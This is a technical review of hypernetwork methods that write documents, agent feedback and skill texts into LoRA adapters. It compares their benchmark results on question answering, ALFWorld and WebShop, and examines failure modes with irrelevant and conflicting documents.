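To test long documents, Charakorn and colleagues hid a sentence giving a four-digit "magic number" in filler text and asked the model for the number. They used a simpler hypernetwork that took activations only from Gemma's sixth layer, and they trained it for three hours on next-token prediction. Its training texts had at most 256 tokens, in up to eight chunks.

At test time, the chunks were up to 1,024 tokens long. Accuracy was perfect up to 8,000 tokens, the most Gemma accepts in its prompt, and nearly perfect up to about 40,000. Gemma with the text in its prompt did equally well up to its 8,000-token limit and then failed.

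Forty chunks is five times as many as the hypernetwork had trained on. The sum works only if the 39 adapters made from filler barely disturb the one with the number. That is a success for the joining method, but the test is little evidence of how much an adapter can hold, because a four-digit number is about 13 bits of information and the question was always the one used in training.

With a 128,000-token text in the prompt, Gemma needed over 12 GB of extra memory to answer, while the adapted model needed under 50 MB at any length. The 50 MB figure probably leaves out the adapter or assumes that it is already merged into W. If each chunk added a rank-8 adapter like the ones in the main experiments, the adapters for 128 chunks would contain about 307 million numbers and take up roughly 600 MB. Accuracy had also begun to fall well before 128,000 tokens.

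### Questions about real documents

The next table shows how the main version of Doc-to-LoRA did on six question-answering benchmarks. "Reading" means that Gemma has the text in its prompt, cut short if it doesn't fit. The last column is a rough floor, calculated from other models' scores without the text. In the top three rows, the floor is based on Qwen3-4B's scores, which Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Encode Once, Answer Many*. In the bottom three, it is based on Qwen3-8B's scores, which *SHINE* reports.

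| Benchmark | Texts | Gemma's F1 when reading | Doc-to-LoRA, % of reading | No text, % of reading (other models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Wikipedia passages | 86.9 | 82.5 | 21 |
| DROP | Passages that require counting or comparing | 45.4 | 65.5 | 20 |
| ROPES | Background knowledge to apply to a situation | 74.6 | 90.6 | 62 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Several Wikipedia articles | 33.9 | 85.7 | 59 |
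| MultiFieldQA | Long articles from various fields | 39.4 | 48.1 | 24 |
| QASPER | Research papers | 38.4 | 53.4 | 33 |

The two highest percentages, for ROPES and 2WikiMultihopQA, are on benchmarks where a model can get more than half of the reading score without any text. So 86% on 2WikiMultihopQA is less impressive than 82% on SQuAD, where a model without the text gets about a fifth of the reading score. On MultiFieldQA and QASPER, most of the answers have to come from the document, and Doc-to-LoRA loses about half of the score. These texts can be up to 32,000 tokens long, while the longest training example had 2,344.

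Training on the benchmarks' own question formats doesn't explain the good results on short texts. The training data included examples from SQuAD, DROP and ROPES. A version trained without them scored slightly higher on SQuAD (83.8%) and ROPES (92.3%) but worse on DROP (57.4%).

In a comparison by Charakorn and colleagues, increasing capacity by raising the rank from 8 to 16 improved the relative score from 81.4% to 89.6% on SQuAD and from 65.5% to 71.1% on DROP, but the score on ROPES fell from 90.6% to 89.5%. They kept rank 8 for the main experiments because it trains faster and takes less memory.

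LLMLingua-2, a simpler method that shortens prompts by deleting less important words, does about as well as Doc-to-LoRA on SQuAD when it keeps 40% of the passage. But the shortened text still has to be in the prompt for every question. Gemma did slightly better on 2WikiMultihopQA and MultiFieldQA with both Doc-to-LoRA's adapter and the truncated text than with the truncated text alone, perhaps because the adapter covered parts that had been cut off.

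The results can depend heavily on the target model. Charakorn and colleagues report, without explaining why, that with Mistral-7B every method they tested for writing long documents into weights did about as badly as giving the model no text.

The model that processes the document doesn't have to be the target model. In one experiment, Gemma-3-4b, which accepts images, processed the input for the text-only Gemma-2-2b. The hypernetwork was trained only on text and was then given photographs. Gemma-2-2b classified each photograph as one of ten things, such as a church, a golf ball or a French horn, with 75% accuracy, against 10% for guessing. Gemma 3 processes images and text in the same layers, so its activations for a picture of a church probably resemble those for a text about one. Choosing among ten very different objects doesn't require much detail, though. Switching to Gemma-3-4b to process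 the documents also lowered the relative score on SQuAD to 70.5%.

### Other ways to read a document and write the layers

Three other systems do the same job with different designs. *Generative Adapter* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2024) came first. SHINE appeared in February 2026, the same month as Doc-to-LoRA, and Zhong and colleagues' CLIK followed in October.

| System | What the generator takes in | Do the layers' updates depend on each other? | What it writes | Meta-training |
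|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Adapter | A sum over all tokens, for each layer | No | Rank 128, attention output matrix | Reproduce and continue texts, then answer questions |
| Doc-to-LoRA | Every token's activations, for each layer | No | Rank 8 per chunk, one feedforward matrix | Match the model that has the text |
| SHINE | 148 memory tokens, from all layers | Yes | Rank 8, all attention and feedforward matrices | Reproduce and complete texts, then answer questions |
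| CLIK | Every token's activations, averaged over layers | Yes | Rank 16, all three feedforward matrices | Match the model that has the text |

Generative Adapter is close to the fast weight programmers of the 1990s. Two learned linear maps turn each token's activations into a value v and a key k, and the update starts as

v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ + …

which is the additive fast weight rule, here applied to a matrix in a pretrained model. In early experiments, the raw sum made the layer's outputs explode or vanish, because a few of its singular values were far larger than the rest. Chen and colleagues therefore apply SVD to a compressed form of the sum, keep the 128 largest components and set all their singular values to 1. This is the reverse of Transformer², which freezes the singular vectors and learns the values.

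Because new text only adds terms to a sum, the generator can update the adapter without going back to the old text. CLIK can't do this. When Zhong and colleagues built the next adapter from an existing one without retraining the generator, the F1 score on SQuAD fell from 46.3 to 25.2. They suggest that the generator has learned to interpret text rather than weights.

In SHINE, the target model uses a trained adapter to process the document followed by 148 extra memory tokens. The activations of these tokens across all 36 layers contain as many numbers as the adapter that SHINE generates. A small transformer mixes the activations, alternating between attention across layers and attention across tokens, and SHINE splits the result directly into the new adapter's A and B matrices. Attention across layers lets deep layers influence the updates to shallow ones, whereas in Doc-to-LoRA the update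 to layer 3 depends only on activations from before layer 3. *SHINE* compares its design to backpropagation, where changes to early layers also depend on later ones.

CLIK processes every token of the document without first compressing it into memory tokens. Its generator has 1.01 billion parameters and starts from a learned placeholder for each piece of the adapter. Each placeholder attends to the document, to the other placeholders in its layer and to its counterparts in other layers. Zhong and colleagues removed the connections between placeholders while keeping the generator about the same size. The average F1 score over six benchmarks fell from 30.0 to 27.6 without attention across layers, to 19.8 without attention within layers, and to 11.4 without either. Most of the benefit of coordinating the pieces therefore comes from attention within layers, rather than the flow between layers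 that SHINE's design emphasises.

Generative Adapter and SHINE also differ in their first stage of training. The adapted model must reproduce a text from the adapter alone, and continue or complete a text when the generator was given only the beginning. Both tasks are necessary, because when Chen and colleagues trained on reproduction alone, the perplexity on continuing a text rose from 7.4 to 34.3. The adapter had stored the text at the expense of the model's general ability to write.

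### When a higher score means less recall

In Chen and colleagues' own tests, Generative Adapter had an F1 score of 31.5 on StreamingQA, a set of questions about news articles. A model fine-tuned on other questions, without access to the articles, scored 19.5. On questions about conversations averaging 2,500 tokens, Generative Adapter scored 40.2, compared with 8.1 for the model without the conversation and 66.0 for the model with the whole conversation in its prompt.

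On SQuAD, Generative Adapter even beats a model that has the passage. Charakorn and colleagues compared it with Doc-to-LoRA on Mistral-7B, with these results in per cent:

| Mistral-7B with | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passage in its prompt | 91.9 | 44.3 | 51.9 |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 83.5 | 44.7 | 51.5 |
| Generative Adapter | 64.3 | 65.2 | 63.2 |

Recall here is the share of the correct answer's words that appear, in order, in the response. Precision is the share of the response's words that belong to the correct answer, and F1 combines the two. Suppose the correct answer is "14 March 1879". The response "He was born on 14 March 1879 in Ulm" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 3/9, so its F1 is 0.5. The response "15 March 1879" is wrong, but two of its three words match, so its F1 is higher, at 0.67.

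Generative Adapter writes short answers because it was trained on short, curated ones. Mistral is wordy even when told to output only the answer, and Doc-to-LoRA imitates Mistral. Generative Adapter therefore has a higher F1 because its answers are shorter, though they contain much less of the correct information. Recall is also an imperfect measure, since a long response has more chances to include the right words. But Doc-to-LoRA's precision is almost the same as that of the model given the passage, so their recall can be compared fairly, and Doc-to-LoRA's is about eight points lower.

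With Qwen3-8B as the target model, SHINE achieved an F1 score of 63.6 on SQuAD, compared with 86.8 for Qwen3-8B with the text and 22.0 without it. On HotpotQA, where questions combine facts from several articles, the scores were 59.0, 68.7 and 26.9, respectively. On 2WikiMultihopQA, SHINE scored 60.2, higher than the 48.7 for the model with the text. But SHINE's training included question–answer pairs from all of these benchmarks, whereas the model with the text had no such tuning. SHINE probably learned what form the answers should take, which would raise its F1 without any better memory of the documents.

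Zhong and colleagues tried to remove such differences by retraining Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE on CLIK's data, with the same target model (Qwen3-4B) and adapter format. They also enlarged both generators to CLIK's size. The table gives F1 scores for prompts that ask for only the answer.

| Qwen3-4B with | Generator parameters | GPU-hours of training | SQuAD | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
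| The text in its prompt | – | – | 71.1 | 50.4 |
| No text | – | – | 15.1 | 16.8 |
| Doc-to-LoRA, enlarged | 1.01 billion | 13,100 | 29.2 | 13.7 |
| SHINE, enlarged | 1.00 billion | 23,700 | 39.8 | 25.3 |
| CLIK, half size | 0.51 billion | 23,500 | 35.4 | 23.7 |
| CLIK | 1.01 billion | 39,100 | 46.3 | 30.0 |

CLIK is the best of the generators here, but it also used the most computing power. With almost equal training compute, the enlarged SHINE did slightly better than the half-size CLIK, so CLIK's advantage may not come entirely from its design.

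The F1 score again depends heavily on answer length, so Doc-to-LoRA did not fail completely, even though its average is lower than that of a model with no text at all. At its original size, the retrained Doc-to-LoRA had a recall of 79.1% on SQuAD, close to CLIK's 81.7%, and its recall was higher than CLIK's on DROP and ROPES. Its precision on SQuAD was only 20.2%, against 39.4% for CLIK. One likely reason is that Charakorn and colleagues had put their training questions inside instructions to answer briefly, while Zhong and colleagues trained every system without such instructions. The retrained version is therefore a poor guide to how the published Doc-to-LoRA performs.

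Questions with invented answers give better evidence for CLIK, because a model can't guess the answers and has to get them from the adapter. Zhong and colleagues made two copies of a passage that differed in one made-up name, number or date, wrote each copy into its own adapter, and asked both adapted models the same question. CLIK got both answers right for 56.3% of the pairs, SHINE for 34.9% and Doc-to-LoRA for 22.8%. With the passages in the prompt, the figure was 88.6%. On passages about fictional people and places, CLIK answered 67.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 54.6% for SHINE, 44.9% for Doc-to-LoRA and 91.4% with the passage in the prompt. Even the best of the three generators therefore answered about a quarter fewer of these questions correctly than a model that could read the short text.

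Much of each adapter is the same whatever the document. Swapping CLIK's A matrices for the down projection between documents lowered its SQuAD score only from 46.3 to 44.9, while swapping the B matrices lowered it to 8.1. Zhong and colleagues then built a version that generates only the B matrices and shares everything else. It writes 1.5 million numbers per document instead of 21.2 million, took about a quarter of the training compute and still averaged 26.4. But it is much worse at following instructions and at tasks other than question answering.

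### Longer texts and larger models

Accuracy falls quickly as a text gets longer, even when the answer is still in it. *SHINE* tested this by joining SQuAD passages together, so that the passage with the answer came with others that were irrelevant. These are the F1 scores:

| Qwen3-8B or system | One passage | 512 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | 86.8 | 85.9 | 85.1 | 84.9 |
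| SHINE | 63.6 | 53.4 | 44.5 | 37.5 |
| Generative Adapter | 70.3 | 48.8 | 43.0 | 39.9 |

Extra passages hardly lower the score when the model reads the text, but SHINE loses two-fifths of its score by 2,000 tokens. Some of that loss may occur because SHINE was trained on at most 1,150 tokens. Its score starts to fall well before 1,150 tokens, however, as one would expect if more and more facts have to share an adapter of fixed size.

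A version called SHINE-R handles longer texts in chunks. Like Doc-to-LoRA, it joins the chunks' adapters at the end, but each chunk also changes how SHINE-R encodes the later ones. After training on texts of up to 18,000 tokens, it scored 22.0 on MultiFieldQA and 20.1 on QASPER, or 44% and 47% of the scores from reading the text. These percentages are close to Doc-to-LoRA's, although the target models differ. SHINE-R came much closer to the reading score on QMSum, which asks for summaries of meetings. It scored 19.9 there, compared with 22.4 for reading the text and 4.8 for no text. Converting a long document to weights may preserve its general content better than its details.

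Most of these experiments used target models with between 2 and 8 billion weights. *Internalizer* (2026) applies the idea to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion, and to documents of up to 4,096 tokens. The central part of its hypernetwork works with different target models, and only thin input and output layers are specific to each one. When the adapted model had to repeat an unseen document, it predicted 84.9% of the tokens correctly, compared with about 63% without the adapter. But the model received the correct preceding tokens at each step, which makes the task much easier than recalling a fact to answer a question. *Internalizer* leaves fine-tuning and measurement on real tasks as the next step.

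## Can an agent improve by having feedback written into its weights?

An agent can improve by having feedback written into its weights on simulated household and shopping tasks, provided it can try each task several times and finds out after each attempt whether it succeeded. Most of the evidence comes from vSFT (verbally supervised fine-tuning), which Wen and colleagues at Alibaba released in November 2026. On the household tasks, a 4-billion-weight model averaged 92.7% success with feedback written into its weights and 78.8% with feedback in its prompt. A language model still has to work out what the agent should do differently, and the hypernetwork then turns that advice into weight changes.

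### From a failed attempt to a new adapter

The household tasks come from ALFWorld, a text-only simulation in which the agent moves around a house by typing commands. One task is to put a clean tomato in the microwave. vSFT works in a loop:

1. The hypernetwork takes in the agent's general instructions, a few worked examples and any feedback so far, and outputs a LoRA adapter.
2. The agent attempts the task with that adapter. Its prompt contains only the task and what has happened during this attempt.
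3. If the agent fails, a supervisor model examines the record of the attempt, along with the earlier feedback and one example of a solved task, and writes new feedback. The supervisor can be the agent's own model or a stronger one.
4. The new feedback joins a queue of limited length, pushing out the oldest entry if the queue is full. The loop then starts again, for up to ten attempts.

The feedback consists of a skill that should apply to other tasks and a reflection on what went wrong this time. In the tomato task, the skill might be to wash an object before carrying it to its destination, and the reflection might be that the agent never went to the sink.

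Writing cₜ for everything the hypernetwork takes in at attempt t, the weights for that attempt are

Wₜ = W + αBₜAₜ, where (Aₜ, Bₜ) = H(cₜ).

The first term is always the original W, so the changes never build up as they do in a delta-rule layer. Only the text in the queue carries over from one attempt to the next. Once an entry leaves the queue, it does not affect later adapters.

### Meta-training on successful attempts

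vSFT uses Doc-to-LoRA's hypernetwork design and starts from its trained weights. Without further training, this hypernetwork gave the agent a success rate near zero, so learning to store documents for question answering had not prepared it to steer an agent.

To get suitable training data, Wen and colleagues first ran agents with Reflexion, a 2023 method that keeps written feedback in the prompt. They kept the final, successful attempt at each solved task and cut it into examples with three parts: the instructions and feedback that had been in the prompt (c), the task and history up to some step (q), and the agent's next action (a). The hypernetwork receives c, the agent receives only q, and training minimises

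−log p_θ+H(c)(a | q).

The agent thus learns to act without the text as it did with it. This resembles context distillation, except that the agent trains only on successes and the loss uses only the action taken, not the whole probability distribution.

Collecting the data took 10,712 attempts on ALFWorld and 86,533 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. That is 3.8% and 9.3% of the attempts in a standard training run with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method. On one GPU, ALFWorld training took 54 hours, compared with 623 for GRPO. These totals leave out Doc-to-LoRA's original training and the repeated attempts that vSFT makes at each new task, which a GRPO-trained agent doesn't need.

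### Results against GRPO and Reflexion

The table gives success rates in per cent for Qwen3-4B, which also acted as its own supervisor. ALFWorld's "seen" split resembles the training tasks more closely than its "unseen" split does. GiGPO is a variant of GRPO.

| Qwen3-4B with | Attempts per task | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plain prompt | 1 | 63.6 | 50.7 | 18.8 |
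| GRPO | 1 | 81.4 | 86.6 | 44.2 |
| GiGPO | 1 | 80.0 | 71.6 | 50.0 |
| Reflexion | up to 10 | 82.1 | 75.4 | 30.8 |
| vSFT, first attempt | 1 | 61.4 | 67.9 | 24.5 |
| vSFT | up to 10 | 92.9 | 92.5 | 49.0 |

Wen and colleagues report in their abstract that vSFT leads GRPO by 8.7 points and Reflexion by 13.9 on ALFWorld, averaged over both splits. The leads in their introduction, 11.5 and 10.8 points, are for the seen split alone. On WebShop, vSFT leads GRPO by 4.8 points and Reflexion by 18.2, but GiGPO has a slightly higher success rate than vSFT.

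The comparison with Reflexion is fairer than the one with GRPO, because vSFT and Reflexion both get up to ten attempts. On the first attempt, vSFT does far worse than GRPO. But extra attempts alone don't seem to explain the difference between vSFT's final score and GRPO's. When Wen and colleagues gave the GRPO agent nine attempts per task, its ALFWorld average rose only from 84.0% to 85.8%. Those attempts used little randomness, so the agent may have repeated many of its mistakes, and more varied attempts might have raised the average further.

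Wen and colleagues also added vSFT to a GiGPO-trained agent without retraining the hypernetwork. In this test, the agent alone got extra attempts, while the feedback methods got only two trials. vSFT solved seven more of the 274 ALFWorld tasks than the agent alone, and Reflexion solved one more than the agent alone. vSFT's gain was much smaller than in the main results.

Both feedback methods also rely on the simulation to report whether each attempt succeeded, so that the agent can stop or try again. Repeated attempts would be less acceptable in real shopping, where the agent might make ten purchases before finding the right product.

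### The same feedback in the prompt or in the weights

vSFT and Reflexion can end up with different feedback, because they fail in different ways. To control for this, Wen and colleagues took the tasks that both methods failed on the first attempt and used identical feedback, either leaving it in the prompt or writing it into the weights. The agent recovered from more of its failures when the feedback was in the weights. They had noticed that the agent often ignored advice in its prompt, whether or not the advice was good.

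Both methods in this test received the same feedback, but their training differed. The hypernetwork had learned from thousands of successful ALFWorld attempts, while the agent with feedback in its prompt had not. A fine-tuned agent partly controls for this difference. With Reflexion, the original agent averaged 78.8% and the fine-tuned agent 83.1%, so ordinary training closes about a third of the gap to vSFT's 92.7%.

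A test on another kind of task suggests that the hypernetwork learned something general about making a model follow text. JSONSchemaBench tests whether a model can produce structured data in an exact format. Adapters from the hypernetwork trained on ALFWorld made Qwen3-4B follow the required format more reliably than instructions in its prompt did, especially for the hardest formats.

### Turning temporary adapters into a lasting change

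vSFT normally makes separate adapters for each task. For a more lasting change, Wen and colleagues collected the adapters from the tasks that the agent had solved in one split and merged them into a single update. They used a weighted form of TIES-Merging, a method for reducing conflicts between updates that push the same weight in opposite directions. With this one update, the agent did substantially better on the benchmark's other split than vSFT does on its first attempt. When a language model instead condensed the feedback into a list of skills for the prompt, the agent barely improved.

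So feedback on some tasks can help with others without staying in the prompt. But the new tasks came from the same benchmark, and the researchers merged the adapters once, after the attempts were over. They did not test an agent that keeps merging its own updates for weeks.

A lasting change could also damage unrelated abilities. Wen and colleagues tested an adapter made from ALFWorld's instructions and examples on SCBench, a set of long-text tasks. The average score fell from 44.3 to 38.6. The score for looking up values in a long list fell from 54.6 to 12.4, while the score for English multiple-choice questions rose from 17.8 to 64.3. These side effects are large for an adapter about household chores, though the merged adapter may behave differently.

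### Written skills as adapters

Many agents use skills, which are documents that people or language models have written in advance to explain how to do a kind of task. An agent usually keeps the skill in its prompt at every step. LatentSkill and Parametric Skills, both from June 2026, use hypernetworks based on SHINE to turn such documents into adapters.

LatentSkill first trained its hypernetwork to produce adapters that let a model reproduce or complete about 171,000 skill documents from GitHub. It then trained the hypernetwork on 737 successful examples by OpenAI's o3 model, covering five ALFWorld skills and three for answering questions with a search engine. On ALFWorld's seen split, Qwen3-8B's success rate was 52.9% with the skill in the prompt and 74.3% with the adapter. On the unseen split, the adapter raised it from 56.0% to 69.4%. The model also processed about 64% fewer prompt tokens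 at each step. On the search questions, accuracy rose from 32.6% to 35.6%.

Separate adapters trained by gradient descent for each skill, using the same o3 examples, reached only 45.7% on the seen split. The 237 ALFWorld examples were spread across five skills, so each adapter had little data. The hypernetwork could also draw on what it had learned from all the other skill documents.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Parametric Skills*, used 106,000 skills and much more practice data. Their first training stage gives extra weight to code, procedures and instructions, so that the adapter doesn't lose a short but essential step. The second teaches the adapted model to apply skills to tasks, and the third uses long records of a coding agent at work. They tested three models on ALFWorld and on SkillEval, which includes more realistic work. These are the scores:

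| Method | ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B | ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-4B | ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | SkillEval, Qwen3-8B | SkillEval, Qwen3.5-4B | SkillEval, Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 56.6 | 26.6 | 57.3 | 43.6 | 58.6 | 60.2 |
| Skill in the prompt | 75.9 | 24.5 | 63.5 | 42.5 | 57.8 | 61.0 |
| One ordinary LoRA adapter | 91.2 | 82.1 | 94.5 | 53.0 | 61.4 | 62.0 |
| Generated adapter | 93.4 | 90.2 | 95.3 | 48.9 | 57.8 | 63.1 |

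The generated adapters do much better than prompts on ALFWorld, but so does a single ordinary adapter trained on about 42,000 ALFWorld steps. On SkillEval, the ordinary adapter beats the generated ones on two of the three models, though it still has the skills available as text. As with Text-to-LoRA, a shared adapter competes well with generated ones when there is plenty of training data for the tasks.

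A skill in the prompt can also be a weak baseline, since it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on both benchmarks. *Skill-to-LoRA* (2026) reports a similar drop for its own set of 21 skills. It trains a separate adapter for each skill on synthetic demonstrations, which makes it a data-mediated counterpart to LatentSkill. With the adapters, the agent's pass rate was 2.9 points higher than with no skill and 5.2 points higher than with the full skill text, so the text lowered the pass rate by 2.3 points.

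### Turning an adapter up or down

A LoRA update has an adjustable strength, α. Raising α improves an agent's success only up to a point, and setting it too high makes the agent perform worse than it would with no update. *LatentSkill* tests nine values from 0, which removes the adapter, to 1.2. On the seen split, success rises from 43.6% at 0 to 74.3% at 0.6, then falls to 22.9% at 1.2. On the unseen split, it rises from 47.0% at 0 to 70.9% at 0.5, then falls to 8.2% at 1.2.

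The best adapter strength depends on the task, and tends to be higher for tasks the unmodified model does poorly on. Using 0.6 for every unseen task would lower the score on heating tasks by about 22 points compared with the best strength for them. For each kind of task, though, the best strengths on the seen and unseen splits were the same or adjacent, so tuning on familiar tasks could help with new ones. LatentSkill's main result for the seen split equals the score at the best of the nine strengths, so it may be slightly too high.

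### Who decides what the agent learns?

vSFT separates choosing a change from writing it, so a different model can do each. Wen and colleagues kept the hypernetwork fixed and tried eleven other supervisors on WebShop. The success rate was 49.0% when Qwen3-4B supervised itself and between 50.4% and 56.0% with the other supervisors. The strongest models did not always give the most useful feedback.

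The hypernetwork's training seems to matter more than the choice of supervisor. The success rate was 50.4% when Qwen-Plus, a stronger model, gave feedback only at test time, and 59.8% when it had also written the feedback in the meta-training data. The hypernetwork therefore also learns what kind of behaviour should follow from a piece of advice, and some of that behaviour may come from its training examples instead of the advice.

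LatentSkill and Parametric Skills separate the two steps further. LatentSkill assumes in its tests that the right skill has already been picked, and Parametric Skills uses a fixed list to match each type of task to an adapter in its ALFWorld tests. The agent doesn't have to decide what it needs to learn in either set of tests.

Parametric Skills does include a loop that revises skills. A language model writes a skill, the hypernetwork converts it, and a verifier checks the adapted model's solution. If the verifier rejects the solution, its feedback goes into a revised skill. This raised Qwen3-8B's score on SkillEval's single-skill tasks from 46.9 to 53.2. Zhao and colleagues then added a shared adapter G, which changes after each accepted solution:

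G_new = 0.9 G_old + 0.1 Δ

where Δ is the latest skill's update, rescaled to a standard size. The model uses its current skill plus 0.05 G. Here, unlike in vSFT, the weights themselves carry something from task to task, though a skill's share of G falls by more than half after seven further successes. The score rose to 56.5, but with a standard deviation of about 3 points. The results don't include a version that keeps the revised skill in the prompt, so they can't show how much of the gain comes from writing it into weights.

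Language doesn't have to make the choice. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RPMem*, describe a memory for agents that talk to the same user over many sessions. A network turns each session into a block of numbers q, and a trained gate z decides how much of the old memory h to keep:

h_new = z ⊙ h_old + (1 − z) ⊙ q

Another network then turns h into a LoRA adapter. On PERMA, a test of memory across sessions, Qwen3-8B scored 85.5% with this method, 13 points higher than with the best text-based memory. The method produces no text describing what the gate keeps or discards, so there is no advice for a person to read.

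A model can also learn what training data to write from how well it performs after training on it. In *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes questions and answers about its experience, and a LoRA adapter is trained on them by gradient descent. Reinforcement learning rewards the agent for finishing the task, which also rewards it for writing useful training data. The form of that data makes a large difference. On LongMemEval-S, a test of memory for long chats, Qwen3-4B had an F1 score of 41.2 after training on questions and answers, 35.4 after training on summaries, and 10.4 after training on the raw text. Reinforcement learning added another 4.9 points, though some of that may come from the agent answering better rather than writing better training data. SEAL also rewards a model for choosing good self-edits and writes them into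 the weights by gradient descent.

vSFT has shown that a small model can write feedback that improves its own next attempt. But its supervisor does not learn which feedback produces good adapters, and it doesn't decide whether an update is needed or how strong it should be. Nor does it check for side effects before the agent uses the new weights. None of the hypernetwork systems here rewards a language model for choosing updates that work well once written. Wen and colleagues propose a different next step, a model that generates its own fast weights without a separate hypernetwork.

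## What happens when written knowledge is irrelevant, conflicting or combined?

A document's adapter can affect every answer, because the operator adds it to the weights before anyone asks a question. With Doc-to-LoRA, this can lower accuracy on questions unrelated to the document. The adapter also often fails to replace a fact that the model knows well. Summing the adapters of eight or more documents makes most answers wrong. Better training data might fix some of these problems, but summing adapters also cannot replace old information with new.

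### An unrelated document

To measure the effect of irrelevant text, Charakorn and colleagues kept SQuAD's questions but replaced each passage with something useless. One replacement was the sentence "You are a useful assistant", and the other was a book chapter of about 4,000 tokens. These are the scores for Gemma-2-2b, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Gemma-2-2b with | The assistant sentence | The book chapter |
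|---|---|---|
| The text in its prompt | 0.201 | 0.175 |
| Doc-to-LoRA's adapter | 0.096 | 0.126 |
| An adapter from context distillation | 0.211 | 0.203 |

All the scores are low because the model has to answer from what it already knows. Turning the assistant sentence into a Doc-to-LoRA adapter, instead of putting it in the prompt, cuts the score by about half. Doing the same with the chapter cuts it by more than a quarter. The sentence did more harm even though it contains no facts the model could confuse with the answer, so the harm probably comes from something the hypernetwork puts into its adapters whatever the text.

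Charakorn and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause. Every training question was about the document, so the hypernetwork may have learned to make the model treat all questions that way. They suggest adding unrelated questions to the training data, but did not test this. The lack of unrelated questions can't be the whole cause, because context distillation also used questions generated from the text and did no harm. But context distillation trains each adapter separately on ten questions, while the hypernetwork trained on millions and could build the same assumption into all its adapters.

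*The Override Gap* (Cheng, Shi and Li, 2026) found less damage on multiple-choice questions. After unrelated documents were written into Gemma, it averaged 90.8% on 26 questions about school subjects, compared with 88.5% without an adapter. On 200 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, Gemma fell from 31.5% to 28.0%, while Mistral-7B rose from 65.5% to 66.7%. Fixed options may protect the model, since it can't answer with something from the document.

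A simple remedy is to apply the adapter only if the question and the document share a content word of at least four letters. With this gate, Gemma scored 31.2% on TruthfulQA, almost the same as without an adapter. But the gate can miss a relevant document that uses different wording. For example, the question "What did WHO ban?" shares no such word with a document that spells out "World Health Organization". Adding a list of 30 abbreviations and lowering the minimum to three letters fixed the failures in a 20-question test, but no list can cover every paraphrase.

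### The wrong fact from the right document

*Doc-to-LoRA Analysis* (Derehag, 2026) studied the method as a possible memory for MidBrain, which builds memory systems for AI agents. On 400 SQuAD questions, Gemma with the adapter answered 65 incorrectly that it got right when the passage was in its prompt. In 46% of these cases, its response matched the answer to a different question about the same passage. For instance, the model might give the year of someone's death when asked when they were born. Without an adapter, 10% of the wrong answers matched this way.

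Some of the matches must be coincidences, and Derehag does not treat 46% as an exact rate of mix-ups. But the result suggests that the adapter stores a passage's facts more reliably than which question each fact answers. A separate probe could detect the words of the missed answers in the hypernetwork's internal representation almost as well as it could for questions the model got right, so the hypernetwork probably still had the information when it produced the weights.

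Derehag trained versions of the hypernetwork that receive the question along with the document, which could help them focus on the right fact, but their F1 scores were between 72.7 and 74.2, slightly below the original's 75.5. More capacity didn't help much either. When Derehag fitted adapters to individual passages with ten steps of gradient descent, F1 at rank 8 rose from 84.6 to 88.2 on facts that the practice questions covered, but fell on the others. Raising the rank to 64 brought no reliable improvement.

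### A fact that contradicts the model

Cheng and colleagues built a benchmark, KID-Bench, with 194 questions about documents that contradict common knowledge. One document moves the 2028 Olympics to Berlin, another sets the speed of light at 250,000 km/s, and a third makes Lyon the capital of France. They sorted the conflicts by hand according to how well established the true fact is. A response counts as correct if it contains the document's version. These are the results for Gemma-2-2b in per cent, with questions about invented companies and people for comparison:

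| Gemma-2-2b with | New facts | Light conflicts | Medium conflicts | Deep conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The document in its prompt | 97.6 | 71.9 | 65.6 | 63.8 |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 96.7 | 57.8 | 55.7 | 46.4 |
| Doc-to-LoRA, some layers boosted | 95.5 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 60.9 |
| Doc-to-LoRA, conflict-aware boost | 97.1 | 78.1 | 83.6 | 71.0 |

Cheng and colleagues blame the size of the update. A model gives each possible next token a raw score, or logit, before it converts the scores to probabilities. Suppose that Paris has a logit of 12 and Lyon a logit of 5, so the model favours Paris by 7. If the adapter raises Lyon by 4 and lowers Paris by 1, it shifts the difference by 5, and the model still answers Paris. The document's version wins only if

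Δ_adapter > Δ_prior

where Δ_prior is the model's original preference for the old answer and Δ_adapter is the shift towards the new one. Doubling the adapter in this example would shift the difference by roughly 10, which is enough for Lyon. The hypernetwork's training doesn't distinguish new facts from corrections, so it has little reason to write a larger update for a fact that the model strongly believes.

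The remedy is to enlarge the adapter after the hypernetwork has produced it. Cheng and colleagues measure the adapter's size in each layer and multiply it by 1.75 in the quarter of layers where it is largest. The conflict-aware version first runs the question through the model without the adapter, then doubles the adapter in the top third of layers unless the model's answer expresses doubt. The answer almost never does, so the conflict-aware version is mostly just a stronger boost.

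Some of the evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks. Cheng and colleagues report that the inequality correctly predicted the outcome for all 194 questions, but this result was guaranteed. They measured the shift from the adapted model's own logits, so the inequality is equivalent to the adapted model scoring Lyon above Paris. They also describe the adapter's shift as roughly constant across documents, but its standard deviation was 1.61 times its mean. They claim more cautiously that the shift doesn't depend on how strongly the model favored the old answer.

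The better evidence comes from sorting the questions by the probability the unadapted model assigns to the true answer. Gemma's unboosted adapter replaced the old fact in 68% of cases in the lowest-probability quarter and 16% in the highest. With Mistral-7B, the rate was between 55% and 59% in the three lower groups and 19% in the highest, which had only 16 questions. The choice of which layers to boost also matters. On 30 deep conflicts, boosting the quarter of layers with the largest updates raised success from 23% to 43%. Boosting a random quarter raised it to 31%, and boosting the quarter with the smallest updates gave no improvement. So the adapter often contains the right change, but at too low a strength.

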